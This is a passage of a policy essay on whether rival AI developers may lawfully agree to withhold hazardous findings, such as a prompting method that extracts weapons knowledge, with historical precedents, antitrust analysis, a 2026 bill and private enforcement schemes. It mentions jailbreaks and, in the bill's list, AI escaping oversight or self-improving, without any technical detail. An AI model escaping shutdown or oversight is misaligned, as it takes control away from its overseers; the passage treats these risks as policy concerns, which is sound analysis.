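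The pause lasted seven months, and no clear breach came to light. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. By then some participants opposed new restrictions, including James Watson, one of the original signatories. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the precautions into rules for its grant holders. Voluntary compliance therefore had to last only until a funder could enforce the rules.

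### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two NIH-funded research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, created forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

In December the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding, but the journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give the details to researchers and health agencies that needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on this kind of experiment. The pause eventually lasted about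 a year.

The plan to redact the papers failed, although both teams kept to it. Officials never found a workable way to share the details selectively, and experts disagreed about whether they should. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised papers and new information and changed its advice, backing full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June, Fouchier's after the Dutch government made him obtain an export licence.

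A private channel like the Frontier Model Forum's would have solved only part of the problem in 2012, because the difficult part was deciding which outsiders to include.

### Horsepox without an agreement

The synthesis of horsepox shows what happens when scientists and journals each decide alone whether to withhold a result, since nobody had agreed to hold this one back. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. David Evans, a virologist in Canada, led a team that recreated horsepox with money from Tonix, an American drug company. A Tonix executive hoped to use it to make a safer smallpox vaccine, according to KPBS (2018). Critics feared that the work would make smallpox easier to recreate.

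Evans described the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016, Tonix issued a press release in March 2017, and the journal *Science* reported the story that July (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2018). Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018, by which time the experiment was public knowledge and a journal could have withheld only the details.

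Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist in 100 pursues work that the rest would leave alone. This is plausible because if each of 100 capable scientists had a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Journals can produce the same effect, since an author needs only one acceptance. If each of three journals had a one-in-three chance of accepting a paper that all of them should reject, there would be a 70% chance that at least one accepted it.

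The curse explains the outcome only if publication was a mistake, and experts disagreed about that. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) described the research as crossing a "red line" in biosecurity. In *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall judged that such work would remain technically difficult even after publication, which would limit misuse by some groups.

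Honest optimism may explain only part of this, because the company paying for the research wanted a product. Koblentz, in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. Fewer people objected when Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had also synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, observed that no one seemed to notice.

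Critics of the horsepox work risked drawing attention to the hazard by objecting publicly. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) points out that press coverage spread the hazardous information efficiently by spelling out the work's implications. Anyone who publicly criticises an AI firm for releasing a dangerous method faces the same problem.

### Why some agreements lasted

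| Case | Who held the work | Rivalry | Shared belief in the danger | Planned end | Power of funders and journals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A few laboratories in several countries | Strong | Weak | None | Journals willing, but only if authors agreed | Failed within weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | American physicists | Strong | Strong after France fell | Later publication, no date | Editors could block papers | Held until the state took over |
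| Cryptography | A few dozen researchers | Moderate | Weak outside the NSA | None | NSA could only ask, but was a large customer | Mostly held, with one famous release |
| Recombinant DNA | Many laboratories | Strong | Fairly strong | A conference within months | NIH funded much of the work | Held for seven months |
| H5N1 | Two teams, plus reviewers and officials | Strong | Divided | None for the redaction | Two journals waited for advice | Full publication after months |
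| Horsepox | One team | Unclear | Divided | No agreement | Funder wanted the work, and any journal could accept it | Published |

Six cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors, especially since several of them changed together. In 1940, for example, belief in the danger grew at the same time as the war brought scientists closer to the government.

The cases are also famous, which makes them a biased sample. Historians may never learn of a secret that held, while leaks attract attention. If scientists had made 20 such agreements and half had held, but historians knew of all ten failures and only two of the successes, the record would show two successes in 12. The sample can also overstate success, because many proposals for secrecy probably fail before anyone records them. Szilard suggested a pact to British physicists in 1935, and few people would know of it if he had not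 later become famous. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how often voluntary secrecy works.

These cases count against the idea that a secret is safer when fewer people hold it. A single team published the horsepox work, while many competing laboratories observed the DNA pause. The number of people who could each release the material on their own seems to have mattered more. Breit needed only a few editors to cooperate before an impatient physicist had nowhere prominent in America to publish, whereas Gilmore could publish without anyone's permission.

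Rivalry was strong in most of the cases, whether they succeeded or failed, so it cannot by itself explain why some succeeded. Its effect depended on what scientists stood to lose by withholding results. Breit protected authors' priority by offering them a dated record and eventual publication, and during the DNA pause leading laboratories stopped at the same time. Szilard's 1939 plan also protected priority, but the French did not trust the others to keep to it.

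Shared belief in the danger looks more important. In 1939 Fermi, Bohr and Joliot all doubted that anyone would build a bomb soon. By mid-1940 the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence had accepted Breit's plan because "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis", though he would have opposed it six months earlier. AI firms would probably agree about the danger of a method that clearly helped people make biological weapons, but they would find it harder to agree about a training method whose harm nobody had yet seen.

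An end date probably helped too. The biologists who stopped work in 1974 knew that a conference would soon reconsider the pause. Breit could offer only later publication, but he could cite the war as a reason to wait. Firms withholding an AI elicitation method may have neither an end date nor an emergency to justify the delay.

The government was involved in every agreement that lasted. It shared members with Breit's committee, was the main funder of the DNA research that was paused, and was both a reviewer and a customer in the cryptography scheme. The 1939 attempt had no such support, but the H5N1 redaction failed despite government involvement. None of these cases clearly shows rivals keeping a finished discovery secret for years entirely on their own.

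AI firms are also harder to restrain through funders and journals than these scientists were. In *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk*, Epstein (2023) cites the horsepox work, which had drug-industry funding, to argue that private research needs separate attention. A large AI developer pays for its own research and can publish on its own website, so no editor or grant agency can stop it. Its managers can stop an employee from publishing, but that doesn't help rivals who want a finding withheld if the managers themselves want to publish it.

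## Whether antitrust law lets rivals agree to withhold

Rivals that want a finding withheld have to agree on it among themselves, and antitrust law treats agreements between competitors with suspicion.

In the United States, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright (per se), including agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. Firms cannot defend these agreements by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

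Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A firm that decides by itself to withhold a finding does not violate it, even if its rivals separately do the same. A higher bar for acting alone is therefore the legally safest remedy for the unilateralist's curse, whereas a vote that binds the losers is an agreement and so falls under Section 1.

A firm that loses a private antitrust case pays three times the damage it caused. Suppose that sharing a finding is worth $10 million to a firm, and its lawyers estimate a 1% chance of losing a case over $500 million in damage. Trebling makes the expected cost $15 million, so the firm keeps the finding to itself. If it paid only the actual damage, the expected cost would be $5 million and it would share. Most of the benefit of a warning goes to other people, so even a small legal risk can outweigh the firm's own gain.

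### Exchanging findings

If the six firms agreed to tell each other about attacks such as the prompting method, courts would normally judge the exchange under the rule of reason. Courts worry most about exchanges of prices, costs and production plans, because these help rivals collude. A list of dangerous prompts contains none of these. Schnabel and Crane, who favour legal protection for AI firms, accept in their Just Security article that some sharing about AI security is presumably lawful already.

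The risk grows when a finding concerns an unreleased model. Rivals who learn that a firm's next model has crossed a danger threshold also learn roughly how capable it is and perhaps when it will go on sale. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may have been the reason.

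### Agreeing to stay silent

An agreement not to publish the prompting method takes no product off the market, because none of the firms sells the method. A court would therefore more likely judge the agreement under the rule of reason. By contrast, a court could treat a joint pause in development as a limit on output and condemn it outright.

The firms could still lose. Customers choose between models partly on safety, so a pact to hide flaws can weaken competition to fix them. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed to withhold X-rays that insurers requested to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and patients would suffer. The Supreme Court ruled against them under the rule of reason, without requiring proof that prices had risen. A company buying access to an AI model might complain that six suppliers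 had conspired to hide a defect. The firms would have a much stronger defense if they had announced the defect and its severity and withheld only the prompts that trigger it.

Courts generally tolerate a restraint that a legitimate joint project needs. Firms can defend a promise to keep each other's findings confidential on that ground, because they would not share findings without it. Joint withholding, however, depends on each firm promising to stay silent about its own findings. That promise is harder to defend on the same ground, because firms could exchange findings without it.

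Courts may give little weight to the firms' real reason for silence, which is to prevent an attack. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. According to Felstead, the Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. AI firms would do better to argue that confidentiality makes them willing to warn each other, and that the warnings give customers safer products.

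An agreement not to use a hazardous training method is the most exposed to an antitrust challenge, because it limits what the firms can make. In 1969 the US government accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without a trial.

### Punishing a firm that publishes

If one of the six firms published the method and the other five agreed to stop warning it about new attacks, lawyers would call that a group boycott, meaning a joint refusal by competitors to deal with another firm. Courts have condemned some boycotts outright, and a sympathetic motive is not enough to save one. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that had refused to supply shops selling copies of its members' designs, although the guild said it was only fighting piracy.

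The Court later narrowed the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), where a buying cooperative had expelled a member. It reserved outright condemnation for cases such as those where the group has market power or controls something a business needs to compete. That helps small cooperatives more than it helps the leading AI developers, because a firm cut off from its rivals' warnings could argue that nobody else has them and that it cannot sell a safe model without them.

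Each of the five could lawfully decide on its own to stop warning the sixth. But some might then keep sharing warnings with it, perhaps because they sell to it or want its warnings in return, which would weaken the penalty.

Felstead identifies the same problem in a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for pausing development when a model fails a safety test. Laboratories that each decide for themselves whether to pause face little legal risk but have little assurance that rivals will pause too. A formal agreement offers more assurance but carries much more legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between on both counts, although one firm's failed test would still hold back the others. The terms that make a pact credible, such as duties to notify, checks on compliance and consequences for defection, also help a plaintiff prove that the pact exists, and the same is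 true of an agreement to withhold findings.

### A standards body instead of a pact

In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) argues that a bare agreement among competitors to restrain innovation is unlikely to work, because courts have generally not supported such agreements and because profit-maximising firms cannot be trusted to choose the right amount of innovation. He thinks competitors should work through a standards body instead, though he allows that courts might accept a bare agreement if the threat were powerful enough.

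Courts have been far more tolerant of private standards. About 600 standards bodies operate in the United States, covering subjects from building codes to medical devices. The Supreme Court first approved standard-setting by competitors in 1925, in a case about maple flooring. It became very suspicious of private safety standards in the 1960s, but courts now apply the rule of reason to any standard that isn't a cover for a cartel.

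Hovenkamp's leading example is *Eliason*, in which a manufacturer challenged a foundation's standards for commercial refrigerators. The court upheld the standards, which gave manufacturers reasonable requirements to follow before selling a product and gave states criteria for their own rules. To win, the manufacturer had to show that the foundation had discriminated against it in favour of competitors, or that the conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". Members of such a body may also agree not to deploy a product that the body has identified as unsafe.

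Two Supreme Court cases mark the limits:

- In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit organised votes within a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code, regardless of merit. Plastic conduit spread rapidly once the association reversed itself.
- In *Hydrolevel* (1982), competitors used false statements to get an engineering society to disapprove a rival's boiler safety device. The Court held the society itself liable.

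An AI standards body could face either kind of abuse. Suppose one of the six firms discovers an attack that works only on the other five firms' models. The five could vote to classify it as too hazardous to publish, mainly to avoid embarrassment, much as the steel makers voted against plastic. Or an expert employed by one of the five could exaggerate the danger in a report to the body. Both abuses would be harder if the body let independent experts vote, gave written reasons and heard appeals.

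Hovenkamp writes about products, so applying his argument to a standard for publication extends it. The extension seems reasonable if the standard covers types of detail, such as the exact prompts in a biological test, and applies equally to members and outsiders. A body that decided case by case whether a particular firm could publish would look more like competitors jointly controlling a rival.

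*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, considers a related approach, in which a professional body for AI developers forbids its members to build unsafe AI. The paper claims only that there is an arguable case for applying the rule of reason to such a ban, and leaves open whether the ban would survive that test.

### Missing guidance and the 2015 law

In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines for firms on collaborating with competitors. The guidelines described how the agencies analysed joint projects and set out "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew the guidelines, which they considered outdated, without replacing them.

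In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. Until they issue it, they advise businesses to review the statutes and case law themselves, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among those that asked the agencies to cover AI safety and security in the new guidance. The International Center for Law & Economics told the agencies that most of the harm from legal uncertainty comes from collaborations that never happen. If that is right, the harm is hard to measure, and nobody can say how many AI findings have stayed inside one firm for legal reasons.

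Firms have other legal routes to coordination, and the lawyer Evan Miller thinks these allow more of it than the debate implies (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Firms can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. They can also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a law on joint research that guarantees courts will apply the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. But Schnabel and Crane point out that advance reviews often take months, and that the Act suits formal contracts better than urgent calls between engineers. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict output.

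Supporters of a new law have a precedent in cybersecurity. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Firms remained nervous, partly because a statement by federal agencies does not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. Congress then passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies exchange information about cyber threats and defences for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law.

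A software flaw discovered by an AI model fits the 2015 law well. A jailbreak might fit too, since it is an attack on a computer system. But a prompting method that extracts biological knowledge from a model is much further from what Congress intended. The law also protects sharing findings and does not mention agreements to withhold them from the public.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105), with a companion bill in the House (H.R. 9914). Schiff's office lists 14 endorsers in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), and Google is the only frontier developer among them.

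The bill covers six risks from AI:

- theft, distillation or weaponisation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that significantly threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of the ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
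- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The prompting method clearly falls under weapons. A jailbreak that only makes a chatbot swear does not fit any of the six.

One exemption would let firms exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, in good faith and solely to deal with that risk. Recipients would have to use the information only for security and adopt reasonable internal controls against other uses. The Senator's office names the Frontier Model Forum as a channel that could benefit, though the text would protect any two or more non-federal organisations.

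The other exemption covers agreements to delay or limit AI itself. The firms would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the planned restriction, and could then go ahead without waiting for approval. The notice would be exempt from public-records requests, and the department could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction and to pursue one. So it seems the department could not simply pass a notice about the prompting method to biosecurity officials who might want to prepare.

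A firm that relied on either exemption in court would have to prove, as more likely than not, that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of security. "Exclusive" allows an insubstantial part of the conduct to serve other purposes. The firms could probably meet that standard if they withheld an attack that works on everybody's models. They would find it much harder to meet if they withheld a training method that they also value as a trade secret, or a flaw that embarrasses them all.

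The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not block the injunction if the firms failed to prove their purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions would probably increase the covered risks overall. A judge might then have to decide whether secrecy protects the public more than it harms it by leaving defenders unprepared, a question on which well-meaning firms disagree.

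### Would the bill protect silence?

The sponsors wrote the bill with shared warnings and delayed models in mind. Its wording fits agreements about findings unevenly.

| Agreement | Would the bill protect it? |
|---|---|
| Exchange the prompting method | Yes |
| Keep a rival's finding confidential | Probably, as part of the exchange |
| Keep one's own prompting method from the public | Doubtful |
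| Leave a hazardous training method unused | Yes, after notice |
| Delay a product that would reveal what is possible | Probably, after notice |
| Jointly stop warning a firm that published | Probably not |

The exemption for limits applies to "the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation of artificial intelligence". A paper containing prompts is not artificial intelligence, so withholding it does not delay a "release" of artificial intelligence. The word "evaluation" also gives little support for an exemption, because an agreement to withhold test results limits their disclosure rather than the testing itself.

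The best argument that the exemption covers the prompting method rests on the word "use". Fewer people can use a model to design a weapon without the prompts, so withholding them limits a dangerous use of AI. A court might accept this, but courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and most of the words in the list describe what developers do with their models. The Senator's office also summarises the exemption as covering the delay or limitation of "high-risk AI models".

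The bill may be more likely to cover training methods. Its definition of AI, borrowed from an earlier defence law, includes "a set of techniques, including machine learning" designed to approximate a cognitive task. A new training technique might therefore count as AI, and an agreement not to publish it would limit its release.

The exemption for exchanges protects firms that "provide or exchange" information, which is close to the opposite of withholding it. It would probably cover a promise to keep a rival's finding confidential, because recipients already have to control how they use the information, but not the finder's promise not to publish its own discovery. Congress could cover that promise by adding the publication of information about a covered risk to what firms may agree to limit. Without that change, an agreement not to publish wouldn't automatically be illegal, but the firms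 would have to defend it under the rule of reason, with triple damages if they lost.

Penalties are riskier still because the bill's exemption for exchanges does not permit "boycotting", price-fixing or dividing up markets. Five firms could therefore lawfully share warnings, but jointly excluding the sixth because it had published would probably fall outside the exemption.

Oddly, the boycott clause mentions only the exemption for exchanges. Suppose five firms, some of which rent out computing power, notify the Justice Department that they will jointly refuse to supply computing power to a developer that has released a hazardous method. They could argue that they are limiting the development of dangerous AI and that the clause does not apply. This is a plausible reading of the text, but the firms would have to prove that they were not also trying to weaken a competitor.

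Even if a court accepted it, some penalties would fail on other grounds. Punishing a firm by withholding warnings leaves its model open to attack, so the Attorney General could argue that the penalty increases the risk it is supposed to reduce. The bill would therefore do little to strengthen the private penalties that an agreement to withhold findings might need.

### The fight over an exemption

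Schnabel and Crane, who contributed to the bill, argue that antitrust fears are now a central reason developers do not cooperate more. In-house lawyers cannot easily let researchers call their counterparts at other firms, and small companies can least afford the legal advice. The article relies partly on employees' remarks in off-the-record meetings and on testimony by the Frontier Model Forum's director about the Forum's caution over distillation.

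Felstead also wants protection, but only narrow protection, with conditions that prevent firms from using it to collude. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, since firms that obey a law are not conspiring. A law requiring developers to withhold hazardous findings would also remove the antitrust problem, but a ban on publication would raise free-speech objections.

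Critics think the firms want protection from competition. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). He does not oppose all collaboration, though, and dissented when the agencies withdrew their collaboration guidelines in 2024. The Trump administration dismissed the firms' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", or trying to keep rivals out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a structure for safety talks instead.

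These critics mainly object to a coordinated slowdown, which would affect every customer and could protect the leading firms from newcomers. Their suspicion is less justified for an exchange of jailbreaks, which gives the firms little power over prices or entry, but more justified for secrecy, which could hide ordinary defects.

On 18 September 2026, four paying users filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow AI development, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Among these, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver,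 and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

A complaint is not evidence that an agreement existed, and public statements by separate companies may show only that they hold similar views. But private customers brought this case, so agency guidance could not have prevented it. The case also gives firms a reason not to say publicly that they will withhold something if their rivals do, although such statements are one of the few ways to build trust in an assurance game.

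*AI & Antitrust* (2026), an exchange of views published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce on 17 November, suggests that most antitrust experts oppose a statutory exemption. The most common view was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation but agency guidance would help. One contributor warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought any explicit coordination would require an exemption or guidance. The Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities, so the answers may overstate opposition to a narrow law on sharing warnings.

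Senators have also tried a faster route than a separate bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. By early December, there was no public sign that either measure had become law.

### State authorisation and European law

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that states can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law, so Congress might not need to act. They rely on the state-action doctrine, under which the Sherman Act does not override a state's own decision to replace competition with regulation.

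*General Exemptions and Immunities* draws the state-action doctrine's two conditions from the Supreme Court's *Midcal* decision. The state must clearly express a policy that permits the restraint, and it must actively supervise what the private firms do, so it cannot simply declare them immune. Mondaq's *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity?* describes Seattle's attempt to let drivers for companies such as Uber bargain collectively over pay. A federal appeals court rejected the city's immunity defence, partly because no state officials supervised the bargaining.

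Supervision is the difficult part for hazardous findings. State officials would need to review the substance of the firms' agreement and be able to change or veto it. They could hardly do that for the prompting method without learning a good deal about it, and few states employ people who could judge it. A state could more easily supervise general rules about which details firms withhold. State approval also wouldn't protect the firms from the laws of other countries.

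The European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but allows an exception for those that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit and restrict no more than necessary. It treats joint research favourably, especially where the partners contribute complementary skills. This treatment should help firms exchange findings, and the exception gives them a clearer basis for arguing safety benefits than *Professional Engineers* does.

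European regulators are strict about agreements that hold technology back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. An agreement among AI developers not to use a training method could raise similar objections, and an American exemption would not protect them in Europe.

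## Enforcement and outside review without the state

A lawful agreement to withhold findings can still fail if firms face no penalty for breaking it. Without a regulator, the other parties can sue a firm that breaks it, stop sharing findings with that firm, take away a certificate or rely on the firm's insurer to penalise it. These penalties differ in who would notice a breach, how much they would harm the firm, and whether they affect developers that never joined the agreement.

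### Confidentiality contracts

The six firms could sign a contract to keep the prompting method secret and pay damages for any breach. A breach by open publication would be obvious. To trace an anonymous leak, the finder can include in each recipient's file a few harmless prompts that appear in no other copy, so that a leaked file points to the firm it came from. This doesn't work for the idea behind the prompts, which an employee can pass on in a sentence.

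Ordinary damages compensate the other parties for their own losses. If publication leads to a biological attack, most of the victims will not be parties to the contract, and the rivals may lose little more than the cost of new filters. The firms could agree on a larger sum in advance, which would also spare them from proving their losses. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum out of proportion to the harm the parties could have expected. Suppose a firm earns $200 million by secretly using a hazardous training method, and its rivals have a 20% chance of proving it. The agreed sum would have to exceed $1 billion to make cheating unprofitable, and a judge might well call that excessive.

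Contracts also depend on the state, because only a court can force a firm to pay. The firms could send disputes to a private arbitrator, which would keep the finding out of a public courtroom, but the winner may still need a judge to collect the money. To avoid this, each firm could deposit, say, $100 million with a bank that pays out when the arbitrator finds a breach. This would mainly shift the burden of going to court from the winner to the loser, who could sue to get its deposit back.

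A contract does nothing about an outsider who finds the prompting method independently.

AI companies already use confidentiality contracts to control the outsiders who test their models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that testers get access at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. A tester who speaks out risks losing access to the next model, which probably restrains testers more than the threat of damages does.

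### Losing access to shared findings

Firms can punish a defector by no longer warning it, as some software developers do, without going to court or meeting its standard of proof. They can act quickly on suspicion, but they can also easily punish an innocent firm. If they act together, they may be running an illegal boycott.

How much exclusion hurts a firm depends on how much it relied on the others. A firm that discovers 5% of the group's findings loses access to the other 95%, while one that discovers 60% loses only 40%. Excluding the larger contributor also deprives the remaining members of their best source of warnings. Exclusion therefore deters the strongest firm least, and that firm may also be the one that expects to win the race soon and so has the most reason to defect.

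A developer outside the exchange has no access to lose, but the promise of access could persuade it to join if it values the warnings more than its freedom to publish.

### Certification

An outside auditor could certify that a developer handles hazardous findings properly. It might check who opened a rival's file, whether the contents stayed with the safety team, and whether training records show any sign of a forbidden method. Rivals are more likely to discover secret use this way than by waiting for a suspiciously good model to appear. But an auditor can't recognise a method without knowing what it is, so each auditor must also be told the secret.

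Firms may also prepare only the records they expect an auditor to see. Navaie proposes random spot checks on research records and a lottery to choose which important safety claims a third party must verify. A certifier could check the files where firms keep hazardous findings the same way.

A firm that loses its certificate risks losing the customers who require one. If a developer earns $20 billion a year and a tenth comes from customers who insist on certification, it risks $2 billion a year. The risk would be much greater if banks, hospitals and cloud providers all insisted. Certification can also affect a firm that never joined the agreement, since that firm would lose the same customers. It won't affect a student who posts a method online, or a developer of free models whose users don't care about certificates.

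The Council on Foreign Relations article compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An auditor paid by the companies it reviews could lose them to a more lenient auditor if it withdraws certificates too readily.

### Conditions set by insurers

An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers use to make clients more careful. They can monitor a client, charge more for greater risk, make cover conditional on safety practices, and refuse a claim when the client has broken the terms. An insurer could require an AI developer to limit who sees a hazardous finding, and refuse to pay for harm resulting from unauthorised publication.

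An insurer can discover poor security during an inspection, but it is less likely to discover that a firm secretly used a rival's training method, at least until somebody makes a claim. A firm that breaks the insurer's conditions faces a higher premium or an uninsured loss. If all insurers set similar conditions, those conditions would affect every developer that wants cover, including those outside the agreement.

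Developers may not want much insurance. If an attack could cause $500 billion of damage and a firm is worth $50 billion, no court can collect the other $450 billion, so the firm has little reason to insure against that part of the loss. Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because somebody else will pay. For Trout, the question is whether the insurer's precautions outweigh that effect, and he acknowledges that critics have found cases where they did not. Some insurers underpriced risks to win customers, and some encouraged clients to avoid liability by hiding information.

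That last habit would be especially harmful here. An insurer worried about lawsuits might prefer that a client never write down that its model helps with weapons, let alone warn five competitors. This would keep the finding secret but leave the other firms undefended.

Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer to cover a few major developers for catastrophes, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Members of a mutual pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to check on the rest. Trout thinks such an insurer is unlikely to emerge without a law requiring cover. The law would also have to stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer of its own. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and might benefit from compulsory insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

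The private penalties deal quite differently with the various ways in which silence can fail.

| What happens | Contract | Loss of access | Certification | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member publishes openly | Damages, after a dispute | Quick, unless the others need the firm | Certificate withdrawn | Higher premium or refused claims |
| An employee leaks anonymously | Damages if someone traces the leak | Possible on suspicion | Audit may reveal poor controls | Inspection may reveal poor controls |
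| A member secretly uses the finding | Damages if rivals can prove it | Possible on suspicion | Best chance of detection | Little chance before a claim |
| An outsider publishes | None | None | Matters only if customers want a certificate | Matters only if the outsider wants cover |

Firms could combine these penalties. A certifier might require developers to sign the confidentiality contract, and insurers might charge certified developers less. This would pressure most companies that sell AI to large businesses, but not outsiders who sell nothing.

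### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could provide some of this certification. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that they planned to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

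The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its founders had not set out its enforcement powers in September, and no public account of them had appeared by early December. The reports name only three founders, so it is unclear whether Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which make up half of the Frontier Model Forum's members, will take part.

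None of the reported tasks is to decide which findings firms should withhold. Incident reporting comes closest, since a standard could specify when a firm must tell others about an attack that works on their models. Auditors could also check how firms handle confidential findings if the authority made that part of their job.

In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an earlier, stronger version of the plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It called for a US-led standards body to which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, but SiliconANGLE reports that once the tests were shown to work, developers could deploy a frontier model in the United States only if it passed. Hassabis also wanted the body to be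 able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The White House considered a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. Stan reports that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies are now trying to build the body without the government backing that could have made its tests compulsory.

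### What a private copy of FINRA would lack

Both versions are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. The industry funds it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

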